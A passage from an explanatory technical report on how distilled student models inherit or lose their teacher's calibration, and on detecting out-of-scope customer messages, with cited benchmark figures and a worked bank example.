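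All these corrections assume only the proportions have changed, but the customers acquired in the takeover also write differently. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) gives a partial check for two classes. A change in proportions alone leaves the AUROC the same, because it doesn't affect how often a random message from one class scores higher than a random message from the other. The bank could compare the student's AUROC for lost cards against disputed payments in labelled samples from both groups of customers. A difference too large to be chance would mean the messages themselves have changed, though similar values wouldn't rule this out.

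## What distillation does to confidence

The bank can correct its student's confidence after training, but it would have less to correct if the student learned good calibration from its teacher. In studies that directly compare students with their teachers, students usually inherit part of a teacher's good calibration but lose much of it on unfamiliar inputs. Two of these studies also include an undistilled model of the student's size, and the student was usually at least as well calibrated.

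### Averaging the teacher's confidence or copying it

Training on plain labels encourages overconfidence. The label term for the message about the broken vase keeps falling as the student's probability for "refund" approaches 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even after the student gets the message right. With a soft label of 0.876, the KL term is lowest when the student's probability is also 0.876, so it discourages any higher confidence. Soft labels therefore act as a regulariser and can improve calibration. Mixing in the true label weakens this effect. With λ = 0.5 and T = 1, the loss is lowest when the student's probability is 0.938, halfway between the teacher's probability and 1.

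A student that is less able than its teacher doesn't have to be overconfident. Suppose the student can't distinguish two messages that the teacher can. The teacher gives "refund" a probability of 0.95 for one message and "delivery" 0.95 for the other. The student can't match both, and its loss is lowest when it gives each class 0.5. It will then be right about half the time, so it is well calibrated.

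This averaging fails if the student memorises the transfer set. It can then reproduce 0.95 for each message without learning what distinguishes them, and it may be just as confident about new messages that it can't tell apart.

The averaging also fails when the teacher states its confidence in words. If the teacher writes "refund, 95% sure" for one message and "delivery, 95% sure" for the other, the student may learn to vary its answer but always add "95% sure". It then states 95% confidence but is right only 50% of the time.

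Real classifiers can show the same pattern. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives accuracy and calibration figures for two teacher–student pairs that sort photographs into 100 categories. The mean confidences below follow from those figures. For the "softened" rows, the researchers divided the teacher's scores by an extra 1.5 before distilling.

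| Teacher and student | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher's confidence | Student's accuracy | Student's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 and ShuffleNetV1 | 79.4% | 88.7% | 72.7% | 89.6% |
| The same, teacher softened | 79.4% | 78.8% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| WRN-40-2 and WRN-16-2 | 75.6% | 86.8% | 75.3% | 86.5% |
| The same, teacher softened | 75.6% | 77.5% | 75.9% | 78.0% |

ShuffleNetV1 is almost 7 points less accurate than its teacher but slightly more confident, so it is overconfident by 17 points, compared with 9 for its teacher. In the second pair, student and teacher are about equally accurate and equally overconfident. Softening the teacher nearly eliminated the second student's overconfidence but left ShuffleNetV1 overconfident by 8 points. A well-calibrated teacher therefore isn't enough to make a much less accurate student well calibrated. These results are for familiar pictures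 only, and the paper gives no calibration figures for students trained without a teacher.

### Classifiers distilled from ensembles

Many direct comparisons use an ensemble (the average of several separately trained networks) as the teacher, because running every network takes a lot of computation. The student is often a single network of the same design as the ensemble's members, so these studies test the effect of replacing several networks with one, not the effect of using a smaller network.

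In *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation*, Englesson and Azizpour (2019) distilled ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. On ordinary test pictures, the student's probabilities were about as good as the ensemble's. On photographs of house numbers, which fit none of the ten categories, the student was more confident than the ensemble.

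Part of the remedy was to have the ensemble label altered pictures separately. Training usually includes cropped and mirrored copies of each picture, and the standard method gives those copies the ensemble's probabilities for the original. When Englesson and Azizpour had the ensemble label each copy instead, the student became noticeably less confident about house numbers. If the bank adds shortened or misspelt copies of its messages to the transfer set, the teacher should label those copies too, since it may be less sure of them than of the originals.

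The gap can be large even when the right answer is one of the available classes. In *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested students distilled from four-network ensembles on pictures with added noise, blur and other corruptions. CIFAR-100 is a similar set of photographs in 100 categories.

| Corrupted pictures | Model | Accuracy | ECE |
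|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble teacher | 73.2% | 0.092 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary student | 72.5% | 0.202 |
| CIFAR-10 | Student with the paper's changes | 73.2% | 0.171 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble teacher | 51.1% | 0.114 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary student | 48.8% | 0.341 |
| CIFAR-100 | Student with the paper's changes | 51.4% | 0.208 |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary student is less than a point behind its teacher in accuracy, but its ECE is more than twice as high, which a bank that checked only accuracy would miss. These figures are from before temperature scaling, which lowered the same student's ECE on uncorrupted pictures from 0.042 to 0.011 and might have removed some of the gap.

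Nam and colleagues explain that the networks in an ensemble can fit their training pictures almost perfectly, so nearly all of them give the same confident answers on those pictures, and the student never learns where they disagree. Among other changes, they alter the training pictures so that the teachers disagree more while parts of the student still agree. Similarly, a bank that fine-tunes its teacher can have the teacher label messages it wasn't trained on, because it will probably be too confident about the ones it was trained on.

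The study also compares distilled students with same-size networks trained on labels alone, though only on familiar pictures. On a set of 200 categories, a ResNet-18 trained on labels alone was 64.8% accurate, with an ECE of 0.104. Distilling from an ensemble raised its accuracy to 68.9%, close to the ensemble's 69.3%, but lowered its ECE only to 0.099, compared with the ensemble's 0.025. With another network design, distillation lowered ECE from 0.099 to 0.067, compared with 0.027 for that ensemble. Distillation therefore didn't harm calibration here. It transferred most of the ensembles' advantage in accuracy and a smaller share of their advantage in calibration.

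Ordinary distillation trains the student only on the ensemble's average prediction, which is part of the difficulty. If that average gives "refund" a probability of 0.5, every member may have given it about 0.5, or half may have put nearly all their probability on "refund" and half on something else. Such disagreement between members suggests that the message is unfamiliar.

In *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (2020), Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues trained a student to predict both the average and the spread of the ensemble members' scores. This doesn't require labelled data. On distorted CIFAR-10 pictures, the student's ECE was comparable to that of its ten-network teacher, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures was slightly lower.

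The approach doesn't always work. When Nam and colleagues tested a later method of the same kind on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, its ECE was 0.217, slightly worse than the ordinary student's 0.202. They used four teachers, and they suggest that such methods estimate the spread poorly from so few.

### Recalibrating a language classifier by distillation

In *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification* (2021), Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal tested whether calibration passes from teacher to student when accuracy stays the same. They trained RoBERTa models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then made the teachers more or less confident by changing the temperature, which leaves their answers almost unchanged. The students' calibration errors generally rose and fell with their teachers', including on other datasets, so students can inherit either good or poor calibration.

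In their main experiment, the teacher averaged two RoBERTa models after correcting each one's confidence, and the student was a single RoBERTa. These are the average ECEs over several language tasks:

| Model | Familiar data | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, no distillation | 0.058 | 0.193 |
| Ordinary student | 0.057 | 0.172 |
| Student of a teacher with a separately chosen temperature | 0.049 | 0.155 |
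| Teacher | 0.045 | 0.154 |

The method in the third row changes how distillation uses temperature. Usually, the student trains at a temperature T but runs at T = 1. If the teacher's probabilities at that T are well calibrated, the student learns to be calibrated when its scores are divided by T, but they aren't divided when it runs. Guo and colleagues therefore chose the temperature that gave the teacher the best probabilities and left the student's scores undivided. The student nearly matched its teacher on other datasets and took half as much compute to run.

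They also measured how much of each improvement in the teacher reached the student on other datasets. Across several calibration measures, students kept a median of about 41% of the gain from averaging two models and 111% of the gain from temperature scaling. Temperature scaling probably transfers better because it softens the teacher's answers throughout the transfer set, while much of an ensemble's benefit comes on unfamiliar inputs outside that set. If the bank distils its five averaged sorters into one to save money, it will probably lose part of the benefit of averaging.

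### Calibrating the teacher first

A better-calibrated teacher can also make its student more accurate. Kim and colleagues distilled 17 teachers into each of two small image classifiers. The teachers' calibration error accounted for 92% and 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy (R²), while the teachers' accuracy accounted for 68% and 56%.

That correlation could reflect other differences between the teachers, but softening the same teacher's probabilities also raised student accuracy in 10 of 11 pairs on CIFAR-100, by 0.1 to 2.2 points. On ImageNet, a small MobileNet scored 68.9% without a teacher, 68.6% with ordinary distillation and 71.6% with a softened teacher.

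Kim and colleagues explain this by treating an overconfident soft label as a mixture of a calibrated soft label and the plain label. If the soft label has weight λ in the loss and the plain label makes up a share k of the mixture, the calibrated part has a weight of only λ(1 − k). With λ = 0.9 and k = 0.5, that is 0.45, so half the weight meant for the teacher's information goes to a label the student already had.

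Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, go further and retrain the teacher to spread its probability across classes on difficult examples. They also edit its soft labels when its first choice is wrong. Suppose the teacher gives the wrong class a probability of 0.70 and the right class 0.20. With the paper's settings, the edit moves 0.35 from the wrong class to the right one, leaving them at 0.35 and 0.55. The other probabilities stay the same. The editing step needs true labels, so developers who distil because they have no true labels can't use it.

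One of the tests uses Banking77, a public set of bank customers' messages in 77 classes. A BERT teacher scored 93.7%, while a four-layer student scored 80.8% with ordinary distillation and 91.2% with the proposed method. The best competing method reached 89.9%, so it achieved much of the same gain.

The evidence that this student is also better calibrated is less direct. The paper's main table reports ECE only on wrong answers, where accuracy is zero by definition, so the figure is the student's average confidence in its mistakes. On Banking77 it was 0.277, compared with at least 0.747 for the other methods. However, a student that was unsure of everything would also do well on this measure. A more informative result is that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time, up from 83% with ordinary distillation. The bank could use these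 confidence scores to decide which answers staff should check.

A prompted language model may not have useful class probabilities, because its output layer learned to predict general text. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, trained a small network to read a 7-billion-parameter model's internal activations and used that network's probabilities as soft labels. On multiple-choice algebra problems, the small network chose the right option 52% of the time, compared with 45% for the model itself. The method requires labelled examples and access to the model's activations, which providers of commercial models rarely give.

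### A teacher that has seen the answer

The bank's reply writer can state its confidence in words, and it may learn to do so from a teacher with more information. This can happen in on-policy self-distillation, where one model is both student and teacher, but only the teacher is given extra information such as a worked solution. The earlier experiment with a 7B R1 student used this setup.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, had models end each answer with a statement such as "Confidence: 0.85". The right figure is the student's own chance of success on the question. Write this as μ(x) for a question x, and write μ_T(x, z) for the teacher's chance when it also sees the extra information z. If the student learns the teacher's level of confidence, the target is too high on average by

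E[μ_T(x, z)] − μ(x)

which is positive whenever the extra information helps. If a model solves a problem in three of eight attempts unaided and always solves it with the solution in view, the target is 1 when it should be 0.375.

The remedy is to replace the stated confidence with the student's measured success rate. Zhang and colleagues have the student answer each question several times. They check the answers and calculate the share that are right. They then write this figure into both the student's answer and the teacher's extra information, leave the teacher's reasoning unchanged, and train as before. Eight attempts per question were enough. The finished student needs only one attempt to state its confidence, so the repeated attempts add computation only during training.

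These results are for Qwen3-8B when the extra information was a demonstration of a good answer. Ranking is the chance that a right answer has strictly higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

| Task | Measure | Before | Self-distilled | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Accuracy | 31.0% | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| Science questions | Mean confidence | 0.897 | 0.972 | 0.382 |
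| Science questions | ECE | 0.587 | 0.486 | 0.266 |
| Science questions | Ranking | 0.307 | 0.387 | 0.599 |
| Using software tools | Accuracy | 64.7% | 67.6% | 70.6% |
| Using software tools | Mean confidence | 0.971 | 0.996 | 0.699 |
| Using software tools | ECE | 0.324 | 0.321 | 0.228 |
| Using software tools | Ranking | 0.396 | 0.085 | 0.555 |

The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that self-distillation makes overconfidence worse. In all eight comparisons, which covered two models, two tasks and two forms of self-distillation, confidence rose but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them shrank. On science questions, for example, confidence rose by 7.5 points and accuracy by 18.1, which narrowed the gap from 58.7 points to 48.1. The models were still badly overconfident after training.

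The clearest harm is on tool use, where the ranking score fell to 0.085. Ties count as failures, and the model's mean confidence was 0.996, so its stated confidence must have been close to 1 on almost every answer. Its ECE hardly changed, but its stated confidence became almost useless for choosing which answers to check.

The remedy helped, though less than one of the paper's headline figures suggests. On tool use, mean confidence came within a point of accuracy, but ECE was still 0.228 because the model was overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others. These errors cancelled out in the average. On science questions, the model became underconfident by 12 points.

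Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on tool use and tested it on science questions. Its ECE on those questions was 0.587 before any training, 0.599 after ordinary self-distillation and 0.358 with the remedy. They describe the 0.599 result as a collapse in calibration, but it is only 0.012 higher than the value before training.

The cause of the high confidence is uncertain. The teacher's extra information originally included a confidence figure close to 1, so the model may have copied that figure rather than become surer because it had seen a solution. Teacher and student are also the same size, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of compression. Applying the remedy to the reply writer would require someone to grade several replies to each training question, because no program can reliably check whether a reply to a customer is right.

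### Students that act over many steps

None of these studies tests the bank's case, in which a small sorter learns from a large prompted model and then receives messages from a new source. There is even less evidence on students that work as agents, carrying out tasks with many steps. An agent handling a disputed payment might look up the transaction, ask the customer for a receipt, contact the shop and issue a refund. The bank would want to know partway through how likely the whole task is to succeed.

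Suppose the bank fits an estimator to records of the teacher's work, and the teacher completes 90% of the tasks that the estimator rates at 0.9. The student may complete only 60% of the tasks with the same rating. It makes mistakes that lead to situations the teacher rarely meets, and it may be unable to recover where the teacher could. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, call this the calibration-transfer gap and define it as the largest such difference at any rating c:

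Δ = max over c of |P(success | rating = c) − c|

where P is measured on the student's own runs. In the example, the gap is at least 0.3. Their review of 120 papers found none that measured calibration for whole tasks on runs produced by a distilled student. On-policy distillation might narrow the gap, since the student trains on situations it gets itself into, but that is untested too.

Good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole task. If an agent gets each of two steps right 90% of the time, it gets both right in 80% to 90% of runs, depending on how often the two errors occur together. That range is much wider over many steps.

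Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a simple estimate based on the step number. Combining all the steps into one ECE also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. The bank should run the student on complete tasks, record its estimated chance of success at fixed steps, and calculate a separate ECE for each. It will need many runs, because few tasks last long enough to reach the later steps and ECE from a small sample tends to be too high.

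## Detecting inputs outside the service's scope

Better calibration can't help the bank's student with a message that fits none of its 20 classes, because any confidence above zero is too high. If a customer asks to cancel a travel insurance policy, which the bank doesn't handle, softmax still divides all the probability among the 20 classes, and the message goes to one of the 20 teams.

A prompted general model can instead be told to choose from a list of classes and answer "none of these" when nothing fits. The list can be changed without retraining the model. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, divided 150 kinds of request into two halves and fine-tuned RoBERTa on one. It sorted 96.8% of that half's requests correctly and 0% of the other half's. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, got about 94% right on each half when its prompt contained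 the relevant list. The 0% follows from the design of the test, since RoBERTa could not output the classes it hadn't been trained on, and a bank that added a product would retrain its sorter. But without a detector for out-of-scope messages, the sorter cannot decline them.

### Six kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a cut-off on confidence. The service declines a message if the student's highest probability is below, say, 0.7. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used the highest probability as the baseline for judging other detectors.

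A second method adds a 21st class, "none of these", and trains the student on examples of it. Real examples are scarce, so researchers often create artificial ones. *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (2021) blends the internal features of messages from different classes to make difficult examples, and adds easier ones that lie far from any class. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024), Arora, Jain and Merugu created them by deleting keywords from in-scope messages or replacing the keywords with random strings. This raised a small model's average F1 on six sets of real customer queries from 0.600 to 0.658.

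A separate yes/no classifier, which uses the same kind of data, labels each message as in or out of scope. The sorter receives only the messages labelled in scope.

The fourth method measures distance in feature space. Before its final scores, the student turns each message into a list of numbers, its features, and messages from one class usually form a cluster. The Mahalanobis distance compares a new message with the nearest cluster:

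d(x) = min over classes c of (ψ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ψ(x) − μ_c)

Here ψ(x) is the message's features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much features vary within a class and how they vary together. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A message 2 units from the class average on the first feature has d = 1, but a message 2 units away on the second has d = 16, because messages in that class are hardly ever that far from the average on the second feature.

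An energy score uses the raw scores s_i, which softmax partly discards:

E(x) = −T · ln Σ_i e^(s_i / T)

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The teacher's scores for the broken vase were 5, 3 and 0, which gave "refund" a probability of 0.876. A strange message with scores of 1, −1 and −4 would get the same probabilities. With T = 1, the messages have energies of −5.13 and −1.13, respectively. Training usually lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so the higher value is a sign that the second message is unfamiliar.

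Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested the energy score on an image classifier and six sets of unrelated pictures. With cut-offs that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, the energy score wrongly accepted 33% of the unrelated ones, and softmax confidence accepted 51%. Fine-tuning the classifier to assign high energy to a large collection of other pictures cut the energy score's rate to 3%. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) applied the score to customer requests, where it also beat softmax confidence, but some out-of-scope requests still passed unless the model had trained on examples of them.

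The last method is to ask a large model whether a message is in scope. In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT a list of supported intents (the purposes a request can have) and asked it to reply "unknown" to anything else. The service also has to check the format of the reply, because in one test with 150 intents, ChatGPT made up a new label for about 8% of the messages.

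| Detector | Data needed to build it | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence cut-off | Labelled in-scope messages | The student's probabilities |
| "None of these" class | In-scope and out-of-scope messages, real or made up | Retraining |
| Yes/no gate | In-scope and out-of-scope messages, real or made up | A second classifier |
| Distance | Labelled in-scope messages | The student's internal features |
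| Energy | Labelled in-scope messages; out-of-scope ones are optional | The student's raw scores |
| Prompted large model | Class descriptions; examples are optional | A call to the model for each message |

Whichever detector the bank chooses, it needs real out-of-scope messages to test it.

### CLINC150

The standard public test is CLINC150, which Larson and colleagues published in 2019. It covers 150 intents in ten areas such as banking, travel and cooking, with 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test requests per intent. Another 1,200 requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing", fit none of the intents, and 1,000 of these are in the test set. Crowd workers wrote all the requests. Out-of-scope requests were hard to collect because only about 69% of those written for the purpose were actually out of scope.

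Larson and colleagues tried the first three kinds of detector on several classifiers. BERT's results were:

| Detector | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class, 100 out-of-scope training examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class, 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Confidence cut-off | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Gate, 250 out-of-scope and 1,000 in-scope examples | 94.4% | 46.5% |
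| Gate, with Wikipedia sentences as extra out-of-scope examples | 96.0% | 40.4% |

The best detector caught 66% of out-of-scope inputs and used a different classifier, which had an in-scope accuracy of 90.9%. Wikipedia sentences helped BERT little, probably because they are so unlike requests to an assistant.

The choice of cut-off may explain part of the gap between the two columns. Larson and colleagues chose the value with the best validation score over all intents, including "out of scope". The validation set had 3,000 in-scope requests and 100 out-of-scope ones. If the score counted every request equally, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 30 more in-scope requests had to catch 30 more of the 100 out-of-scope requests to get the same score.

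In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) got much better results on CLINC150 with a cut-off that accepted 95% of in-scope requests. RoBERTa then caught 87.5% of the out-of-scope requests by confidence and 92.7% by distance. These figures are slightly optimistic because the cut-off is set on the test data itself. Some of the remaining errors were mistakes in the dataset, which labels a request for today's weather forecast as out of scope even though weather is one of the dataset's intents.

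Podolskiy and colleagues also compared BERT and RoBERTa with their distilled versions. The distilled models were worse at detecting out-of-scope inputs by confidence, but about as good at detecting them by distance. A bank that already has a student therefore has good reason to try distance first. The evidence is limited because the students learned the task from human labels. The comparison also had no undistilled model of the same size, so the worse detection by confidence could come from size alone.

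### Requests close to the supported ones

Most of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests have little to do with any one business. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, checked 100 of them and found four about banking and none about credit cards. A real bank's customers mostly write about money, so the out-of-scope messages it receives will often resemble requests it can handle.

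To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues took the 15 banking intents in CLINC150 and removed five that were similar to some of the others. "Transfer" and "bill due" became out of scope, for example, while "pay bill" and "bill balance" stayed in. They did the same for credit cards. From Banking77, they removed 27 of the 77 intents at random. They then trained classifiers on the remaining intents and used a confidence cut-off. These are RoBERTa's results with ten training examples per intent:

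| Supported intents | Out-of-scope requests | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on banking | Unrelated | 89.2% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| 10 on banking | Similar | 76.6% | 86.4% | 72.7% |
| 10 on credit cards | Unrelated | 87.5% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| 10 on credit cards | Similar | 81.0% | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| 50 from Banking77 | Unrelated | 70.3% | 94.0% | 73.3% |
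| 50 from Banking77 | Other banking requests | 59.7% | 79.1% | 55.8% |

The last column exaggerates the difference, because the first two tests had 1,000 unrelated requests but only 350 similar ones. With 1,000 of each, about 88% of the flags in the second row would have been right. The other columns don't have this problem and also show that similar requests are harder to detect. In-scope accuracy falls because a cut-off high enough to catch similar requests also rejects many supported ones.

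Shared vocabulary doesn't fully explain the problem. Zhang and colleagues hid the words that easily confused intents had in common, which reduced one request to "I'd … to make my … … better". RoBERTa still assigned it to "credit limit change" with a confidence of 0.86. More training data didn't solve the problem either, because it also made RoBERTa more confident about similar out-of-scope requests. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) found that in newer language models, too, similar inputs were much harder to detect than unrelated ones. Detection performance dropped especially sharply on CLINC150 for a 2-billion-parameter model.

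Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these errors are built into the methods. Confidence can be low because a message is out of scope, or because an ordinary message is ambiguous between two classes. Distance can be large because the subject is new, or only because the wording is unfamiliar. Podolskiy and colleagues' detector accepted an out-of-scope request in CLINC150 to read out a friend's text message, which is close to the supported intent of sending one. A lost-card report in heavy slang might be far from every cluster and still belong to the lost-card team. According to Li and colleagues, larger models, more data and training on outliers don't remove this mismatch between what the methods measure and whether a message is in scope.

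### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 5% of the bank's messages are out of scope, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of 10,000 messages:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| In scope | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 875 flags are right, or 46%, and 100 out-of-scope messages get through. In general, if a share π of messages is out of scope, and the detector flags a share r of those and a share f of the others, then

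share of flags that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

On the CLINC150 test set, where 18% of the requests are out of scope, 78% of the same detector's flags would be right. If only 1% of the bank's messages were out of scope, 14% of its flags would be right. The detector is equally good in all three cases, so a bank that reads a precision figure (the share of flags that are right) in a paper should recalculate it for its own traffic. The same goes for the area under the precision–recall curve, a widely used summary score, which depends on how common the positive cases are, as *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* points out. AUROC doesn't, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC even when most of its flags are wrong.

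Low precision also occurs in real services. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on 6,492 messages from a company's live dialogue system. A small classifier proposed three intents for each message, and Llama 3.1 8B either chose one of them or labelled the message out of scope. Without fine-tuning, Llama detected 40% of the out-of-scope messages. Fine-tuning raised this to 70%, but with or without it, only 51% of the messages Llama flagged were out of scope.

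Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama without real out-of-scope messages. They paired each training message with three wrong intents and trained the model to answer "out of scope". The bank could make examples from its own labelled messages in the same way.

### Small trained models against large prompted ones

Rodrigues and Vas ran the most direct recent comparison, on the full CLINC150 dataset. They trained RoBERTa with an extra class for out-of-scope examples, but gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the list of intents. The last column is calculated from the paper's recall and F1 figures.

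| Model | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope caught | In-scope wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.0% | 58.1% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 89.2% | 85.6% | 3.5% |

The paper describes in-scope accuracy as comparable, but Claude's was almost 7 points lower than RoBERTa's, and about half of that gap came from Claude refusing requests it should have accepted. At these rates, RoBERTa would flag about 310 of the bank's 10,000 messages as out of scope, 93% of them correctly, and miss 210 out-of-scope messages. Claude would flag about 760, 56% of them correctly, and miss 72.

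This comparison doesn't show that small models are bad at detection. RoBERTa flagged so few in-scope requests that it could have used a much stricter rule. Podolskiy and colleagues' RoBERTa, using a distance-based detector, caught 92.7% of out-of-scope requests while wrongly flagging 5% of in-scope ones, which is roughly level with Claude. The choice of detector and cut-off therefore matters at least as much as the choice of model. This may be partly why *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) calls the findings on large and fine-tuned models contradictory.

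Prompted models also differ enormously from one another. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave models instructions for 21 narrow jobs, such as a bank's helpdesk or a medical scheduler, including what to refuse. They then asked questions that belonged to the job and exam questions that had nothing to do with it. Some of the results in English were:

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused |
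|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |
| Qwen-3, 8B | 87.5% | 99.0% |
| Qwen-3, 1.7B | 81.6% | 18.5% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly everything, while GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of the in-scope questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku could have looked fine in a test of only in-scope questions, and GPT-4o mini in a test of only out-of-scope ones. The best models did well on both, and all of them are older than the models a bank would choose now. But the out-of-scope inputs were exam questions, which are about as unrelated to a service as inputs get, and many models refused far fewer of them when Lei and colleagues disguised them as in-scope requests.

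Lei and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning makes models worse at refusing off-topic questions, which was true on average but not for every model. Switching reasoning on lowered the refusal rate of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 from 97% to 38%, but raised that of the 30-billion-parameter version from 82% to almost 100%. The bank therefore has to test the exact model and settings it will use.

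The list of classes also affects how well a model detects out-of-scope messages. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of supported intents from 5 to 40, the share of out-of-scope messages that ChatGPT caught fell from 73% to 32%, while a fine-tuned detector's share fell only from 91% to 77%. Arora and colleagues found that newer models also got worse with more intents, and with broader ones. These results come from 2023 and 2024 models, but they suggest an easy experiment: the bank could replace a broad class such as "payments" with several narrow ones and see whether the teacher declines more accurately.

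### Setting the cut-off

The bank should set the cut-off using a random sample of real messages that it hasn't used for training. Staff label each message with its class or as out of scope. If 5% of messages are out of scope, staff need to read about 4,000 to find 200 of them. If the cut-off catches 80% of those 200, that rate has a margin of error of ±5.5 percentage points.

The next step is to run the detector on the sample, try different cut-offs, and scale the results up to a typical 10,000 messages. With invented numbers for a confidence cut-off:

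| Decline below | Out-of-scope caught | In-scope flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right | Out-of-scope missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 1% | 395 | 76% | 200 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 5% | 875 | 46% | 100 |
| 0.9 | 96% | 20% | 2,380 | 20% | 20 |

The best row depends on how much harm each error does. If a missed message does ten times as much harm as a wrong flag, counting each miss as ten wrong flags gives totals of 2,095, 1,475 and 2,100, so 0.7 is best. Larson and colleagues care more about misses, since a wrongly flagged customer can rephrase the request. At 5%, though, wrong flags can far outnumber misses, and if flagged messages go to staff, the choice may depend on how many messages they can read.

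Rules from research papers can give the bank a poor cut-off. Zhang and colleagues chose the cut-off with the highest sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall. Their rule would select 0.9 in this table if accuracy falls only because of wrong flags. It gives a percentage point of each measure equal weight, but for the bank a point of in-scope accuracy is 95 messages and a point of recall is 5. Liu and colleagues set the cut-off so that the detector accepts a fixed, high share of familiar inputs. This method needs no out-of-scope data and controls the number of wrong flags, but it doesn't show the bank how many out-of-scope messages get through.

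Testing a detector on recipes or match reports, for lack of real out-of-scope messages, may overstate how well it will work. Suppose it catches 98% of those texts but only 60% of unsupported banking requests. If 400 of 500 out-of-scope messages are banking requests and the other 100 resemble the test texts, it will catch 240 + 98 = 338, or 68%, and miss 162 instead of the 10 expected from the test. The developer might also choose a lower cut-off because it is enough to catch recipes, which would let even more banking requests through.

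Until the bank has enough real examples, it can use Zhang and colleagues' method. The bank would remove a few of the 20 classes, train a student on the rest, and count how many messages from the removed classes the detector flags. If the bank has both a "mortgage query" and a "loan query" class, removing only "mortgage query" would make a hard test. Removing a class unlike any of the others would make an easier one. This tests the detection method rather than the final student, which will train on all 20 classes.

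### Testing the detector under shift

A detector can fail under shift even if the sorter doesn't. Confidence, energy and distance all respond to unfamiliar wording, so they may flag in-scope messages from the acquired bank's customers. In the calibration example, every message belonged to one of the classes, but the student had low confidence on 10% of ordinary messages and 30% of shifted ones. A cut-off between the two confidence levels would wrongly flag 30% of the new customers' in-scope messages, three times the rate for ordinary messages. If 5% of the new customers' messages were out of scope, the detector would wrongly flag 2,850 of every 10,000 they sent.

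Models can also miss more out-of-scope messages when the source of the messages changes. Arora and colleagues trained or prompted models with examples from a shopping assistant, then tested them on the assistant's queries and on questions from a forum, with the same 13 intents. Claude 3 Haiku caught 59% of the assistant's out-of-scope queries but only 4% of the forum's. Mistral Large fell from 62% to 27%, and the small model fine-tuned with made-up negative examples fell from 15% to zero. The samples contained only 91 and 56 out-of-scope queries, and the forum's may have been closer to the supported intents. Even so, a good result on one source was a poor guide to performance on the other, for both large and small models.

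The bank therefore needs four test sets for its detector, covering in-scope and out-of-scope messages from its own customers and from the acquired bank's. It should set the cut-off on its own customers' messages and keep it fixed when testing on the acquired bank's, because a new cut-off for each source would hide the problem. It can then try the same detector on the label-trained small model and the fine-tuned teacher to find out whether a weakness comes from distillation, size or narrow training. Retraining changes the student's features and scores, so the old cut-off may no longer give the same rates.

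## Training a student to keep more of the teacher's robustness

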